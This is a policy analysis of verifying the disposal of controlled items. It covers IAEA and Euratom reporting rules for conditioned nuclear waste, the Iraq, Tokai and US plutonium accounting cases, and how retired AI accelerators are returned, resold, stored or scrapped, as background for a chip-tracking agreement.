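| Previous location | Building RA-14, AEC-NRC site | Requested | Required |
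| New location | Ruritania Waste Storage Facility, 700 Highway 13, Far Away | Requested | Required |
| Date of the move | – | No field | No field |
| Identity of each block | – | No field | No field |

If Ruritania left out all the optional information, the IAEA would learn only that some hulls had gone from one address to another. It could then ask under Article 2.c for more detail relevant to safeguards. The amounts of plutonium and uranium can come from the report that Ruritania filed when safeguards ended, so nobody has to measure the blocks again. The addresses must be exact enough for the IAEA to find the place on a map and give unambiguous notice of a visit.

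One such shipment is of little use to a diverter. Its 15 blocks contain 35 g of plutonium, so 8 kg would require about 3,400 blocks. A large theft would probably involve many blocks over several years, and a list of each year's moves does not show how many blocks should be left in each store.

In Part (b), Ruritania gives notice that it will process one tank of highly radioactive liquid containing 180 g of plutonium. It will do the work in Building RA-15, where the tank already stands, from 30 November 2002 to 30 May 2003. The stated purpose is to recover the plutonium and turn the rest into glass. Ruritania must give notice because it plans to recover the plutonium; making glass alone would not require it. Ruritania dated the declaration 2 May 2002, 212 days before the start, and could have waited until 3 June. If the dates or the place change, it should inform the IAEA.

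### The rules in the EU

Operators in the EU report to the European Commission, which runs Euratom's safeguards. The current rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025). In its announcement, the European Commission (2025) gave 6 July 2025 as the date of entry into force. The new regulation replaced Regulation 302/2005, but operators continue to use the old waste forms until 16 October 2028. The old forms cover the same four subjects as the new ones:

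| New form | What it covers | Deadline | Main details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further processing | Retained or conditioned waste, if elements will be separated | 200 days before the start | Item identifier, waste type, weights, places, dates, purpose |
| Shipments and exports | Any conditioned waste sent to another installation | 31 January | Date, receiver, conditioned form, weights |
| Receipts and imports | Any conditioned waste received from another installation | 31 January | Date, sender, conditioned form, weights |
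| Changes of location | Conditioned waste with plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233 | 31 January | As in the table above |

The EU deadlines are earlier than the protocol's, by 20 days for processing and about three and a half months for the yearly reports. This presumably leaves time to check the information and pass it to the IAEA.

The forms for shipments and receipts go well beyond Article 2.a.(viii). They cover conditioned waste of any radioactivity level, and they include thorium and all kinds of uranium. For each transfer between EU installations, the Commission also receives reports from both the sender and the receiver, which it can compare. But both operators may take the weights from existing records, and the sender must give the receiver the necessary information. The comparison could therefore reveal a shipment that never arrived, but probably not a canister that arrived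 with less plutonium than recorded.

Operators that treat or store retained or conditioned waste must also keep their own accounts of it, including a stock list updated every year and a record of all changes, so that they can work out the book inventory on request. They do not have to send the usual monthly reports or yearly material balance for conditioned waste. When a country joins the EU, its operators have 30 days to give the Commission a starting list of the nuclear material they hold in conditioned waste on which IAEA safeguards have ended. The Additional Protocol has no such list.

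France is partly exempt because it has nuclear weapons. French operators have to report shipments and receipts of conditioned civil waste, but the rules on notice of processing and on changes of location do not apply there.

### Visits to the waste

The Additional Protocol gives inspectors a right to visit the places that states declare under Article 2.a.(viii), known as complementary access. The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and the activities it plans. It can give two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases, if the waste is on a nuclear site where inspectors are also carrying out an inspection. Visits take place during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and state officials may accompany the inspectors.

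At the waste store, inspectors can look around, count items, measure radiation and take samples. They can also examine records of how much material there is, where it came from and what happened to it. The state can ask for "managed access", for example to protect commercial secrets or meet safety rules, but it cannot use this to stop the IAEA from establishing that there is no undeclared activity.

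Article 4.a forbids the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors cannot go through every declared waste store each year as they might go through the items in a plant's inventory. They visit selected places to make sure that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. They don't need a specific suspicion to request a visit, but a state can expect that inspectors will not visit most of its waste stores in a given year.

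The protocol also does not list seals among the measures for these waste locations, although it does for places on a declared nuclear site. If a store is outside such a site, inspectors may have to leave it unsealed, and would then have no intact seal on their next visit to show that the contents were unchanged.

A larger problem is that the state does not report a closing stock, so inspectors have no running account to compare with what they find. Suppose safeguards ended on 300 cement blocks in Building RA-14, and Ruritania later declared that it had moved 15. The IAEA would have to calculate from the termination report and every later declaration that 285 blocks should remain. If inspectors found only 270, the IAEA could ask where the other 15 had gone. But if Ruritania had left the number of items blank, a count of 270 would not contradict its declaration.

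Measuring the blocks would help only a little. An inspector could compare the plutonium in a block with the average recorded at termination, but individual blocks may differ from the average, and the original measurement may have been poor. In the EU, an inspector could ask to see the operator's stock list, which would be a better basis for comparison, although an operator who had removed blocks could also have falsified the list.

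If the IAEA finds an inconsistency, it must let the state explain before it draws a conclusion. It must usually give the state that chance before requesting a visit to resolve the matter, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

### States without the protocol

In June 2025, 47 states with safeguards agreements had no Additional Protocol. These states do not have to make declarations under Article 2.a.(viii) or give inspectors complementary access. For conditioned waste, the IAEA still has the commitments the state made when safeguards ended, but these alone do not allow inspectors to visit a store and check that the waste is still there.

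Inspectors might still see the waste if it is at a plant they visit for other reasons. A separate waste store is harder to reach. The IAEA notes that a waste site may fall outside its legal categories of inspected places if nobody customarily uses nuclear material there, which could be true of a store that holds only waste with terminated safeguards. The comprehensive agreement provides for special inspections when the IAEA considers its information inadequate, but the agency needs the state's agreement to visit places outside routine inspection.

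## What happened when disposal was badly recorded or not witnessed

An inspector who did not witness a reported disposal may wrongly suspect a state that destroyed what it declared, or may accept a waste entry that hides a theft. In Iraq, inspectors spent more than a decade trying to confirm destruction that had mostly taken place. In Japan and the United States, errors in plutonium waste records were large enough to hide many thefts, although nobody has shown that any occurred.

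### Iraq's secret destruction of its weapons

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 km. Iraq had to let international inspectors supervise the destruction, and the Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to do this. According to an UNSCOM briefing (1998), Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and hid 85, and declared 30 "special" warheads, made for chemical or biological agents, and hid 45.

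In late June 1991, Iraqi guards fired warning shots over a team of nuclear inspectors, who still photographed undeclared uranium enrichment equipment. The *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq’s WMD* (2004), by the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, describes what followed. Iraqi leaders feared another war, and a senior official told the scientist Mahmud Bilal to destroy all hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. Bilal replied that this was impossible. His staff carried out most of the destruction in July, but everyone forgot about 10 tons of a mustard gas ingredient until a month after the rest had been destroyed.

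In March 1992, Iraq told UNSCOM about the secret destruction, after it was too late for inspectors to witness it. Iraq said it had also destroyed most of the records.

Inspectors had the most success with the Scud missiles that Iraq had imported. By 1997, UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819:

| What happened to the missiles | Number |
|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 |
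| Used in the Iran–Iraq war | 516 |
| Used in tests and experiments | 69 |
| Used in the Gulf War | 93 |
| Destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision | 48 |
| Destroyed by Iraq alone | 83 |
| Not accounted for | 2 |
| Total imported | 819 |

Even this count relied partly on Iraq's own statements. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and a successor body, UNMOVIC, resumed inspections in November 2002. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) sorts about 100 open questions into 29 groups and says that inspectors could not confirm the fate of 14 Scuds. Iraq said it had used them as targets in interception tests, but UNMOVIC doubted that it would have used valuable missiles that way.

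Other items were harder to trace. UNMOVIC could not match about 50 conventional Scud warheads to any remains. Iraq had destroyed some engine parts so thoroughly that inspectors could not count them, which weakened its case. Inspectors found the remains of 43 to 45 of the 45 hidden special warheads, but this count was not convincing because Iraq had admitted planting extra nose cones at a destruction site to make the numbers add up. Iraq also claimed to have destroyed 15 biological warheads together at one place, but the physical evidence there contradicted this.

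Inspectors had no reliable total for the R-400 bombs that Iraq made itself. Iraq first declared 1,200 and later 1,550, and said it had destroyed the list of serial numbers. At least 300 to 350 bombs, about a fifth of the higher total, remained unaccounted for. In early 2003, Iraqi workers dug up a firing range and recovered eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 fragments. UNMOVIC did not expect this to settle the question, because biological and chemical bombs had identical-looking base plates and nobody knew how many bombs Iraq had made.

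UNSCOM (1999) warned that many of its balances started from totals Iraq itself had declared. Such a balance can show that a declared bomb is missing, but not that an undeclared one exists.

Inspectors had to estimate how much anthrax Iraq had ever made. Iraq declared 8,445 litres and said it had destroyed all the anthrax it had not put into weapons. UNSCOM found live anthrax at the declared disposal site but could not tell from this how many litres Iraq had poured out there. UNMOVIC had information that Iraq had held 7,000 litres more than it declared, and calculated that Iraq's fermenters could have made that much in the first two weeks of 1991. This would have taken about 140 kg of yeast extract, and Iraq had reported 167 kg lost or stolen. UNMOVIC concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had not been destroyed and might still exist.

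On 7 March 2003, the day after this paper's date, UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the inspectors needed either the missing items, if they existed, or credible accounts of them. UNMOVIC had few authentic documents, so it was trying to interview people who had taken part in the destruction 12 years earlier. The invasion began later that month.

The Iraq Survey Group found only a small number of old chemical munitions and judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The group's annex *Bulk BW Agents* concludes that Iraq had probably made thousands of litres of undeclared anthrax, but that there was only a very small chance any had survived until 2003. Iraqi staff had dumped deactivated anthrax within sight of a presidential palace, and said they never declared it mainly because they feared what the regime would do if it found out. UNMOVIC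 was therefore right that Iraq's production figure was false, though the anthrax probably had not escaped destruction as UNMOVIC believed.

The Iraq Survey Group could go anywhere and question captured officials, but it could not physically verify the destruction either. It relied heavily on Bilal's account and called this a weakness in its analysis. Most officials said 550 missing mustard shells had burned in an accident, while a former head of Iraq's weapons industry said Iraq had kept them. In one case, digging supported Bilal's account. He said Iraq had mixed 157 tons of an ingredient for the nerve agent VX into soil near Fallujah, and excavations accounted for about that amount.

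Iraq lacked disposal records, but it had also made false declarations. It denied having a biological weapons programme until 1995. According to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005), it admitted only to laboratory research on VX in 1991, then declared in 1996 that it had made 3.9 tonnes. After so many false declarations, inspectors had good reason to reject an unsupported one. But Iraq's most important claim in 2003, that the stockpile was gone, was largely true, and by then Iraq could not prove it. A state that had never lied but had destroyed its weapons in the same way would have had the same gaps in its evidence, and would have had to rely on its reputation.

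### Plutonium that bypassed the measuring tank at Tokai

The IAEA had been inspecting Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant since it began operating in 1977. By 2003, the plant had extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium from 1,003 tonnes of spent fuel, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). That was 206 kg less than the government expected. Dawn's *Plutonium ‘missing’ at Japanese N-plant* (2003) described the shortfall as enough for 25 nuclear bombs.

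The 206 kg was the difference between the power companies' figure for the plutonium they sent and Tokai's figure for what it received, not material unaccounted for inside the plant. Power companies cannot weigh the plutonium in spent fuel, so they calculate it from how the fuel burned in the reactor. Tokai's staff measured it only after they had cut up the fuel, dissolved it, filtered the liquid and run it into a measuring tank. A shortfall at that tank could come from a wrong calculation, an unrecorded loss on the way or a theft.

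A working group of Japanese officials, IAEA staff and the plant's operator traced most of it. Japan's science ministry published the results in MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report on accounting at the plant:

| Explanation | Plutonium, kg | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| In highly radioactive liquid waste, some of it since turned into glass | 106 | Better analysis of the tanks and a new estimate for the glass |
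| Radioactive decay before the fuel reached the measuring tank | 29 | Calculation for the years before 1994 |
| Stuck to the hulls and other metal left after dissolving | 12 | Neutron measurements with a new instrument |
| Unexplained | 59 | Attributed to errors in calculation and measurement |
| Total | 206 | |

The 106 kg of plutonium had never reached the measuring tank. The filter in front of the tank caught undissolved particles, and the liquid that staff used to wash the filter carried plutonium straight to the waste tanks. Only about 4 kg had reached the waste by the expected route, through the measuring tank and the extraction process.

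Correcting the accounts took years. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA and Japan agreed only in 1996 to take random samples of the liquid waste already in the tanks. In 1998, the IAEA told Japan that the samples did not match the operator's declarations. Japan settled the corrected figures in 2003, and MEXT conceded that this had taken too long. The IAEA remained confident throughout that nobody had diverted plutonium. Besides the material balance, it had evidence from surveillance, inspections and checks on the plant's design.

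The error was still serious. The tanks and glass held about 13 significant quantities of plutonium missing from the accounts. A diverter could have tried to recover it later, though the intense radiation would have made this difficult. The unexplained 59 kg is another seven significant quantities. MEXT considered it reasonable because it was only about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, close to the 1% uncertainty the IAEA expects at a reprocessing plant. That explanation is fair, but an error of that size could also conceal the loss of 8 kg.

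### The US plutonium balance

Investigators at Tokai could later sample the waste tanks, which still held a large part of the missing plutonium, but the United States had buried much of its early plutonium waste. In 1996, the US government published an account of the plutonium it had made and used since 1944. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944* (2012) updates that account to September 2009. The department was checking its own records, which mainly cover the weapons programme.

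The estimate of plutonium in waste rose from 3.9 to 9.7 tonnes between the two reports. Most of the increase, about 4.4 tonnes, came from new discards, chiefly residues that the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado had once set aside for recovery. The other 1.4 tonnes came mainly from higher estimates for old waste, including 0.4 tonnes in storage tanks at Hanford, a plutonium production site in Washington State, and 0.8 tonnes in solid waste from Rocky Flats.

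Rocky Flats recorded 332.5 kg of plutonium in the waste it produced between 1954 and 1970 and sent to Idaho for burial. The revised figure is 1,101.2 kg, more than three times as much. The estimate for 1960 rose from 4.4 to 70.3 kg, while the estimate for 1968 fell from 68.1 to 25.5 kg. The Department of Energy blames the instruments of the period, which could not reliably measure what was in a waste container.

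Over the same decades, the department had lost track of some of its plutonium. It calls the missing amount its inventory difference, or material unaccounted for. The total fell from 2.8 tonnes in the 1996 report to 2.4 tonnes in the 2012 report because workers recovered plutonium while they emptied and closed old buildings. Rocky Flats was responsible for 0.9 of the 2.4 tonnes, and the department attributes about 0.8 tonnes of that to the understated waste shipments. It had not yet moved this amount from the inventory difference to waste, which would reduce the national difference to about 1.6 tonnes.

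This explanation is plausible, but the close match is weaker evidence than it looks. People who know how much plutonium is missing have a reason to find that amount in the waste, and the new figures come from the two sites' own information and calculations. The department warns that its waste estimates have "a wide margin of uncertainty". If someone had stolen 8 kg from Rocky Flats in 1960, the 66 kg correction for that year would have hidden the loss.

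The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium wastes from the US nuclear weapons complex* gives an even higher estimate, that US weapons plants discarded 12.7 tonnes of plutonium between 1944 and 2009. This is hard to reconcile with the official balance, in which 7.8 tonnes went to waste and 2.4 tonnes are missing. Even if all the missing plutonium were in the waste, the total would be only 10.2 tonnes. The 12.7-tonne estimate could be right only if the United States made more plutonium than it recorded or now has less in stock than it recorded. The department acknowledges some uncertainty about early production. Its own waste estimate of 9.7 tonnes is below the 10.2-tonne maximum, so the balance is useful for testing claims about waste, even though it cannot rule out a theft.

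### Missile destruction that the other side could confirm

The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, could watch or otherwise confirm the destruction of each other's weapons under two treaties. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and the START treaty of 1991 cut their long-range nuclear forces. As Baker describes, each side also reported the number, types and locations of all its treaty-limited weapons, and the other checked those reports with satellites and on-site inspections. Each side therefore already had a list of the other's missiles and could cross off those that were destroyed.

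Baker finds no known major failure of verification under INF, START or its successor New START. The treaties' verification systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Baker's example is the development of a banned type of missile, not a false claim of destruction. The record therefore supports witnessed destruction, but the satellites and prior lists probably account for much of that success.

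Iraq allows a closer comparison because it destroyed similar weapons both with and without witnesses. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 missiles in early July 1991, and Iraq secretly destroyed most of the others from the middle of that month. The supervised destruction led to no comparable dispute. Iraq also declared 30 special warheads in 1991 and destroyed 29 of them under supervision, while UNSCOM took the last one away for analysis. In March 2003, UN News' *3 more Iraqi missiles destroyed under UN supervision* reported that Iraq had destroyed 58 Al Samoud 2 missiles under UN supervision since the beginning of the month. It also mentions an interview with an Iraqi about chemicals that Iraq had destroyed on its own in 1991.

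While inspectors supervised the destruction of 48 missiles, Iraq was hiding 85 others, which the supervision did not reveal. A witness can confirm that an item was destroyed, but an independent count is also needed to establish how many items there were.

### How far the cases apply to chips

Chips can be counted, so they are more like Iraq's Scuds than its anthrax. The records would determine whether they are as easy to trace as the imported missiles or as confusing as the R-400 bombs. Suppose owners say they have destroyed 40,000 chips without witnesses. Inspectors could not account for two of Iraq's 85 hidden missiles, and the same rate would leave about 900 chips in doubt. The rate for the R-400 bombs, about a fifth, would leave 8,000 in doubt. Baker is concerned with AI development that takes thousands of chips, so 8,000 could matter. An agreement could probably tolerate a few dozen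 missing chips without treating them as a violation.

The plutonium cases apply less directly, because counting chips doesn't require a neutron detector. But an owner who recorded scrap by weight would have a similar measurement problem, because a tonne of mixed server parts might contain many accelerators or none. Any exit that bypasses the count, such as the return of faulty chips to their manufacturer, may also be comparable to Tokai's filter.

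An old chip record would also be harder to check than an old nuclear one. Much of Tokai's waste was still in tanks, and the bombs Iraq destroyed left pieces in the ground. Shredded fragments may not be enough to identify the chips or show whether they ever worked, so the evidence would have to come mainly from records made at the time or from witnesses. The nearest precedent is the engine parts that Iraq destroyed too thoroughly for anyone to count.

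Some doubts about disposal would matter less as the chips aged. UNMOVIC judged that any botulinum toxin left from 1991 would no longer be active, so a hidden stock of it was not a danger in itself. But it rejected Iraq's argument that old missile propellant had expired, and still wanted proof of its destruction. Parties to a chip agreement could similarly disagree about when old accelerators stop mattering, particularly if they are still useful in large numbers.

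The political setting would differ too. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes the inspections in Iraq as part of a unique regime, which the Security Council imposed as an enforcement measure after a war. States that joined a chip agreement voluntarily would probably start with less suspicion of one another, but they might give inspectors weaker powers to search for missing items.

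## Where AI accelerators go when their owners retire them

Data centres often retire chips that still work, and only some of these end up in a shredder. Companies record most of what happens to a retired chip, but for their own purposes. Accountants record a server's value, sellers record payment, and scrap dealers mostly record weight. No one has to track a particular chip from the factory to the shredder.

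| Route | Who holds the chip | Usual record |
|---|---|---|
| Return after a fault | Owner, then the server maker or chip maker | Support ticket and replacement order |
| Lighter work | Same owner | Internal asset list, if someone updates it |
| Storage | Owner or a warehouse | Stock list |
| Sale | Broker or IT asset disposition firm, then the buyer | Invoice, often with serial numbers and proof of wiping |
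| Stripping for parts | Dismantler, then several buyers | Parts list |
| Shredding and metal recovery | Recycler, then a smelter | Certificate of destruction, weight of scrap |
| Export as scrap | Exporter, then a foreign recycler | Shipping and customs papers |

An IT asset disposition firm wipes, resells, dismantles or destroys retired equipment for its owner.

### Faults and returns

A chip that fails under a warranty or support contract usually goes back to the company that supplied it. Estimates of how many chips leave this way vary at least tenfold, mostly because people count different things as failures.

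The best-known figure for accelerator failures comes from Meta's 2024 report on training Llama 3 405B with 16,384 H100 chips, which NVIDIA introduced in 2022. According to *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers*, a digest of news and company reports, the cluster had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 148 to the GPUs or the links between them and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Those 220 faults equal 1.3% of the number of chips, or about 9% a year.

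The 9% probably overestimates the share of chips removed, because staff can clear many faults without replacing anything. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied 855 days of logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its 848 A40 and A100 chips logged 63,253 errors, and the usual remedy was to reset the chip or restart the machine. One chip produced about 99% of the 38,905 errors of the most common type. Only six chips had uncorrectable memory errors of the kind that leads staff to replace a chip, and in four the built-in repair failed. Cui and colleagues think staff probably replaced these few. Delta's error counts are therefore a very poor guide to how many chips were removed.

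Old chips can be fairly reliable too. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, a model NVIDIA released in 2018, for a year. They report an annual failure rate of 6.25%, but this includes five ordinary processors and two network cards. Only one V100 (0.8%) failed. They had stress-tested the chips and rejected weak ones beforehand, so an unsorted batch would presumably do worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites much higher failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, apparently for hardware in general, with many failures needing repair by the vendor.

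| Hardware | Period | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 H100s at Meta | 54 days | Interruptions due to GPUs, links or memory | About 9% a year |
| 848 A40s and A100s on Delta | 855 days | Chips with uncorrectable memory errors | 6 chips, 0.7% in total |
| 128 used V100s | 1 year | Failed chips | 1 chip, 0.8% a year |
| IBM's AI clusters | – | Hardware failures | 2–5% a month |

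A dishonest owner could use this range to hide many working chips. If an owner has a million chips and 1% fail each year, the owner could report a failure rate of 9%, cite Meta's experience, and remove 80,000 working chips from the account.

Honest returns can also cause miscounts. NVIDIA's support contracts for data-centre systems include advance replacement, so a customer may receive a new chip before sending back the faulty one, and for a while have two chips where the register lists one. The maker may then repair the faulty chip and supply it to someone else, so a chip that one owner reported as failed is in use again under another owner.

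The returns are growing. According to the same digest, NVIDIA's warranty payments rose from $81 million in 2024 to $894 million in 2025. At $25,000 a chip, the 2025 sum would replace about 36,000 chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that NVIDIA's newer B200 costs about $6,000 to make, and at that cost the same sum would replace about 150,000. Some of the money presumably went on repairs and other equipment, so the real number could be well below either figure.

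### Lighter work

Companies tend to train models on their newest chips and can move older ones to inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. RecycleNation, a recycling directory, lists this as one of the most common second uses. The chip may stay in the same rack, so there is no sale or waste to document.

Accelerators can remain in use for training the most advanced models longer than the pace of new releases suggests. IFP, a Washington think tank, found that earlier generations did so for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still mainly used Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, although its successor, Blackwell, was already on sale.

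Older chips are much better suited to some models than to others. Figures from Cao and colleagues imply that matching one B200 takes about 36 V100s on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but nearly 400 on one with 70 billion. A register that counted every chip as one unit would therefore be a poor measure of what a stock of retired V100s could do.

### Why a write-off is not a retirement

Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it, a practice called depreciation. When that period ends, the server has no value in the accounts, or only a small residual one. The large cloud companies used these periods in 2025:

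| Company | Depreciation period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6 years | Up from 4 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 6 years | Up from 4 |
| Amazon | 5 years | Down from 6 in January 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Up from 4, in steps |

Amazon attributed its cut to the shorter life of AI equipment. All four figures are for servers, so the accounts may not list individual chips.

If a company depreciates a $30,000 chip evenly over six years, the chip's book value falls by $5,000 a year and reaches zero at the end of the sixth, even if the chip still works. If the company scraps the chip after two years, it writes off the remaining $20,000 at once. Book value is therefore a poor guide to whether a chip is still in use, and US tax value is a worse one. Under a 2025 law, a company can deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the year it enters service, so a nearly new chip can have a tax value of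 zero.

People in the industry disagree about how long AI accelerators last. In a widely circulated estimate, an anonymous Google engineer gave them one to three years under heavy use. Conventional supercomputers typically run for five to seven years before their owners upgrade, repurpose or decommission them, according to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025). In November 2025, investingLive (2025) reported NVIDIA's finance chief as saying that A100s from six years earlier were still running, although NVIDIA had released the A100 only about five and a half years before, in May 2020.

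Rents are better evidence, because customers don't pay for chips that have stopped working. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract, which rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years before, and some renewals run to 2028. In May, NVIDIA said on its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that rents had risen 20% for the H100 and nearly 15% for the A100 since January. By November, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, NVIDIA reported that customers had renewed long Hopper leases at up to twice the original price. NVIDIA has an interest in persuading buyers that its chips last, but SemiAnalysis found the same trend, drawing on a survey of more than 100 market participants.

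On 3 November 2026, Akash Network, a rental marketplace, listed average prices of $2.73 an hour for an H100 and $1.49 for an A100 with 80 GB of memory. An A100 rented out all year at that price would bring in about $13,000. The chip draws about 400 watts, so its electricity would cost about $350 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cooling, space, the rest of the server and idle hours would reduce the profit considerably more, but an owner whose A100 has a book value of zero still has a strong reason to keep it in service.

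Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues instead that each new generation offers more performance for the money, which lowers the price of old chips, and that a glut could make prices collapse. In 2026 the chip shortage has outweighed that effect. If the shortage ended suddenly, owners might retire several years' worth of chips within a few months. An owner short of electricity might also remove a profitable old chip because a new one would earn more from the same power. Retirement dates therefore depend on the market at least as much as on a chip's age, so an inspector could not predict them from a depreciation schedule.

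### Storage

Owners keep some chips after removing them from the rack, either as spares or until they can be sold, repaired or moved to another cluster. Cao and colleagues provide 10% more GPUs than their cluster needs, and Cui and colleagues calculate that large systems may need 5–20% spare capacity to cover failures. Much of that capacity may be plugged in and ready rather than on a shelf.

An owner of a million chips who keeps 10% in reserve would have 100,000 chips that are not needed on an ordinary day. Stored chips are much like retained waste at a nuclear plant, because they are idle but their owner could put them back to use. Owners usually record these chips on a stock list that only they see.

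### Resale

Large operators often sell older hardware to smaller cloud companies, according to Hashrate Index, a vendor in this market. The seller recovers some money and the buyer gets a cheaper chip. Brokers and disposition firms arrange many sales, and online marketplaces have begun to specialise in AI accelerators. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (July 2026) reported the launch of a service that matches buyers' requests with suppliers of those two models.

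There is less data on how many used chips are sold than on their prices. Cao and colleagues expect each product cycle to bring millions of used GPUs to market, but they infer this from NVIDIA's 2023 shipments of more than 3 million data-centre GPUs and a typical replacement period of three years, not from sales counts. The lease renewals of 2026 suggest that many of those chips have stayed where they were.

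Prices vary greatly by model, and also by seller. Laurent (2026) warns in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* that the published figures are asking prices from particular sales channels. HOBI, a disposition firm, gives a price range for retired H100s in *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, and Spheron gives one for new H100s in *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026).

| Chip | Price new | Price used | Source of the used price |
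|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | $10,000 at launch | $60 | Cao and colleagues, bulk purchase, March 2026 |
| A100, 40 GB | $12,000 at launch | $1,900 | Cao and colleagues, eBay, March 2026 |
| A100, 40 GB | – | $7,800 | Laurent, refurbished, third quarter of 2026 |
| A100, 80 GB | – | $5,800 | Cao and colleagues, March 2026 |
| H100 | $25,000–35,000 in July 2026 | $18,500 | Cao and colleagues, March 2026 |
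| H100 | – | $15,000–20,000 | HOBI |

The two prices for the smaller A100 differ by a factor of four. A refurbished chip has passed tests and may come with a warranty, which explains part of the gap but surely not all of it. RecycleNation's claim that refurbished GPUs sell for 40–70% of their original price could be about right for the H100, but it is far too high for the V100, which now sells for less than 1% of its launch price.

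Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to their prices:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

P₀ is the launch price, t is the number of months since release, τ sets how long the price takes to fall, and β sets how sharply the fall speeds up. For the 40 GB A100, P₀ is $12,000, τ is 61.7 and β is 4.66. For March 2026, 70 months after release, the curve gives about $2,000, close to the observed price. For March 2028 it gives about $10, which is hard to believe when the larger version of the chip still rents for $1.49 an hour. The curve describes past prices well, but it would be a poor basis for a rule about when old chips stop mattering.

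Resale value also affects how an inspector should read a report of destruction. At $60, a V100 may not be worth the labour of testing, wiping and packing it, so its owner might well have it shredded. An owner who reported shredding thousands of working H100s would be claiming to have given up more than $15,000 on each. The owner may have a good reason, such as a contract that requires destruction, but should be able to show it.

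A lawful sale normally leaves an invoice, and a careful seller also records serial numbers and checks the buyer. US export controls apply to a used H100 as they do to a new one, so the seller has to consider where the chip may go next. But the chip's maker may not learn of the sale. NVIDIA's enterprise support covers only the original purchaser and ends when the equipment changes owners, so the company loses one of its main ways of learning where the chip is.

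The second-hand market is probably small for chips that cloud companies design for themselves, because few outsiders could easily run one without the designer's software and matching equipment. You et al. estimate that Amazon had deployed 2–3 million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, and Google uses its TPUs both for its own models and for cloud customers. These chips may be more likely to go straight to scrap, in which case the same company would have ordered, operated and written off the chip. As with a discard from a plutonium plant, no buyer's record would exist to compare with the owner's.

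### Parts and scrap

Dismantlers can earn more from a server by selling its components separately. Cao and colleagues bought GPUs, processors, memory, motherboards and network cards second-hand and assembled them into new servers with eight GPUs each. Their 128-GPU cluster cost about $32,000 in 2024 and would have cost about $22,000 in March 2026. A register that listed only servers would have lost track of these GPUs when someone took the old servers apart, so it would have needed an entry for each GPU.

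Components that nobody wants go to a recycler, who shreds them and sells the fragments for their metal. The recycler may issue a certificate of destruction, with or without serial numbers. After that, the material is usually traded by weight, mixed with scrap from other owners.

US law requires firms to track hazardous waste from the site that produces it to the site that disposes of it. But according to *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers*, shredded circuit boards on their way to recycling are exempt if they are in secure containers and free of certain batteries and mercury parts. The exemption makes sense for pollution control, since the boards are a raw material by then, but it means that federal records for tracking retired chips can end when the boards are shredded.

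Exported scrap is even harder to track. The shipping papers may list only a weight and a general description such as "circuit boards", and the exporter may not know whether a foreign recycler will dismantle the boards or test and resell them. Unless someone recorded the serial numbers before loading, the owner's scrap record and the recycler's record of what it received could be matched only by weight.

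### How many chips there are

A register would need to start with a count of existing chips, and nobody outside the industry has a reliable count of older ones. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, puts the total sold at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. This unit measures computing power, and an A100 counts as about a third of an H100, so the number of actual chips is higher.

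The figure is a running total of sales, so it covers the additions in the material balance but none of the removals, and it includes chips that have since failed or been shredded. The sales are also estimated. For the third quarter of 2022, Epoch AI estimates 215,200 chips by taking NVIDIA's A100 revenue as $2.58 billion and the price as $12,000. It considers anything from about 165,500 to 279,500 plausible, which would leave an inspector using this method uncertain about more than 100,000 chips from a single quarter.

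Counting chips in known data centres gives much lower numbers. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counts 460,904 deployed Hopper chips in the clusters it tracks, but only 41,208 A100s. The A100 figure is less than a fifth of what NVIDIA probably sold in that one quarter of 2022. The rest may be working in untracked clusters, in storage, resold or destroyed, and the two sets of figures cannot show which.

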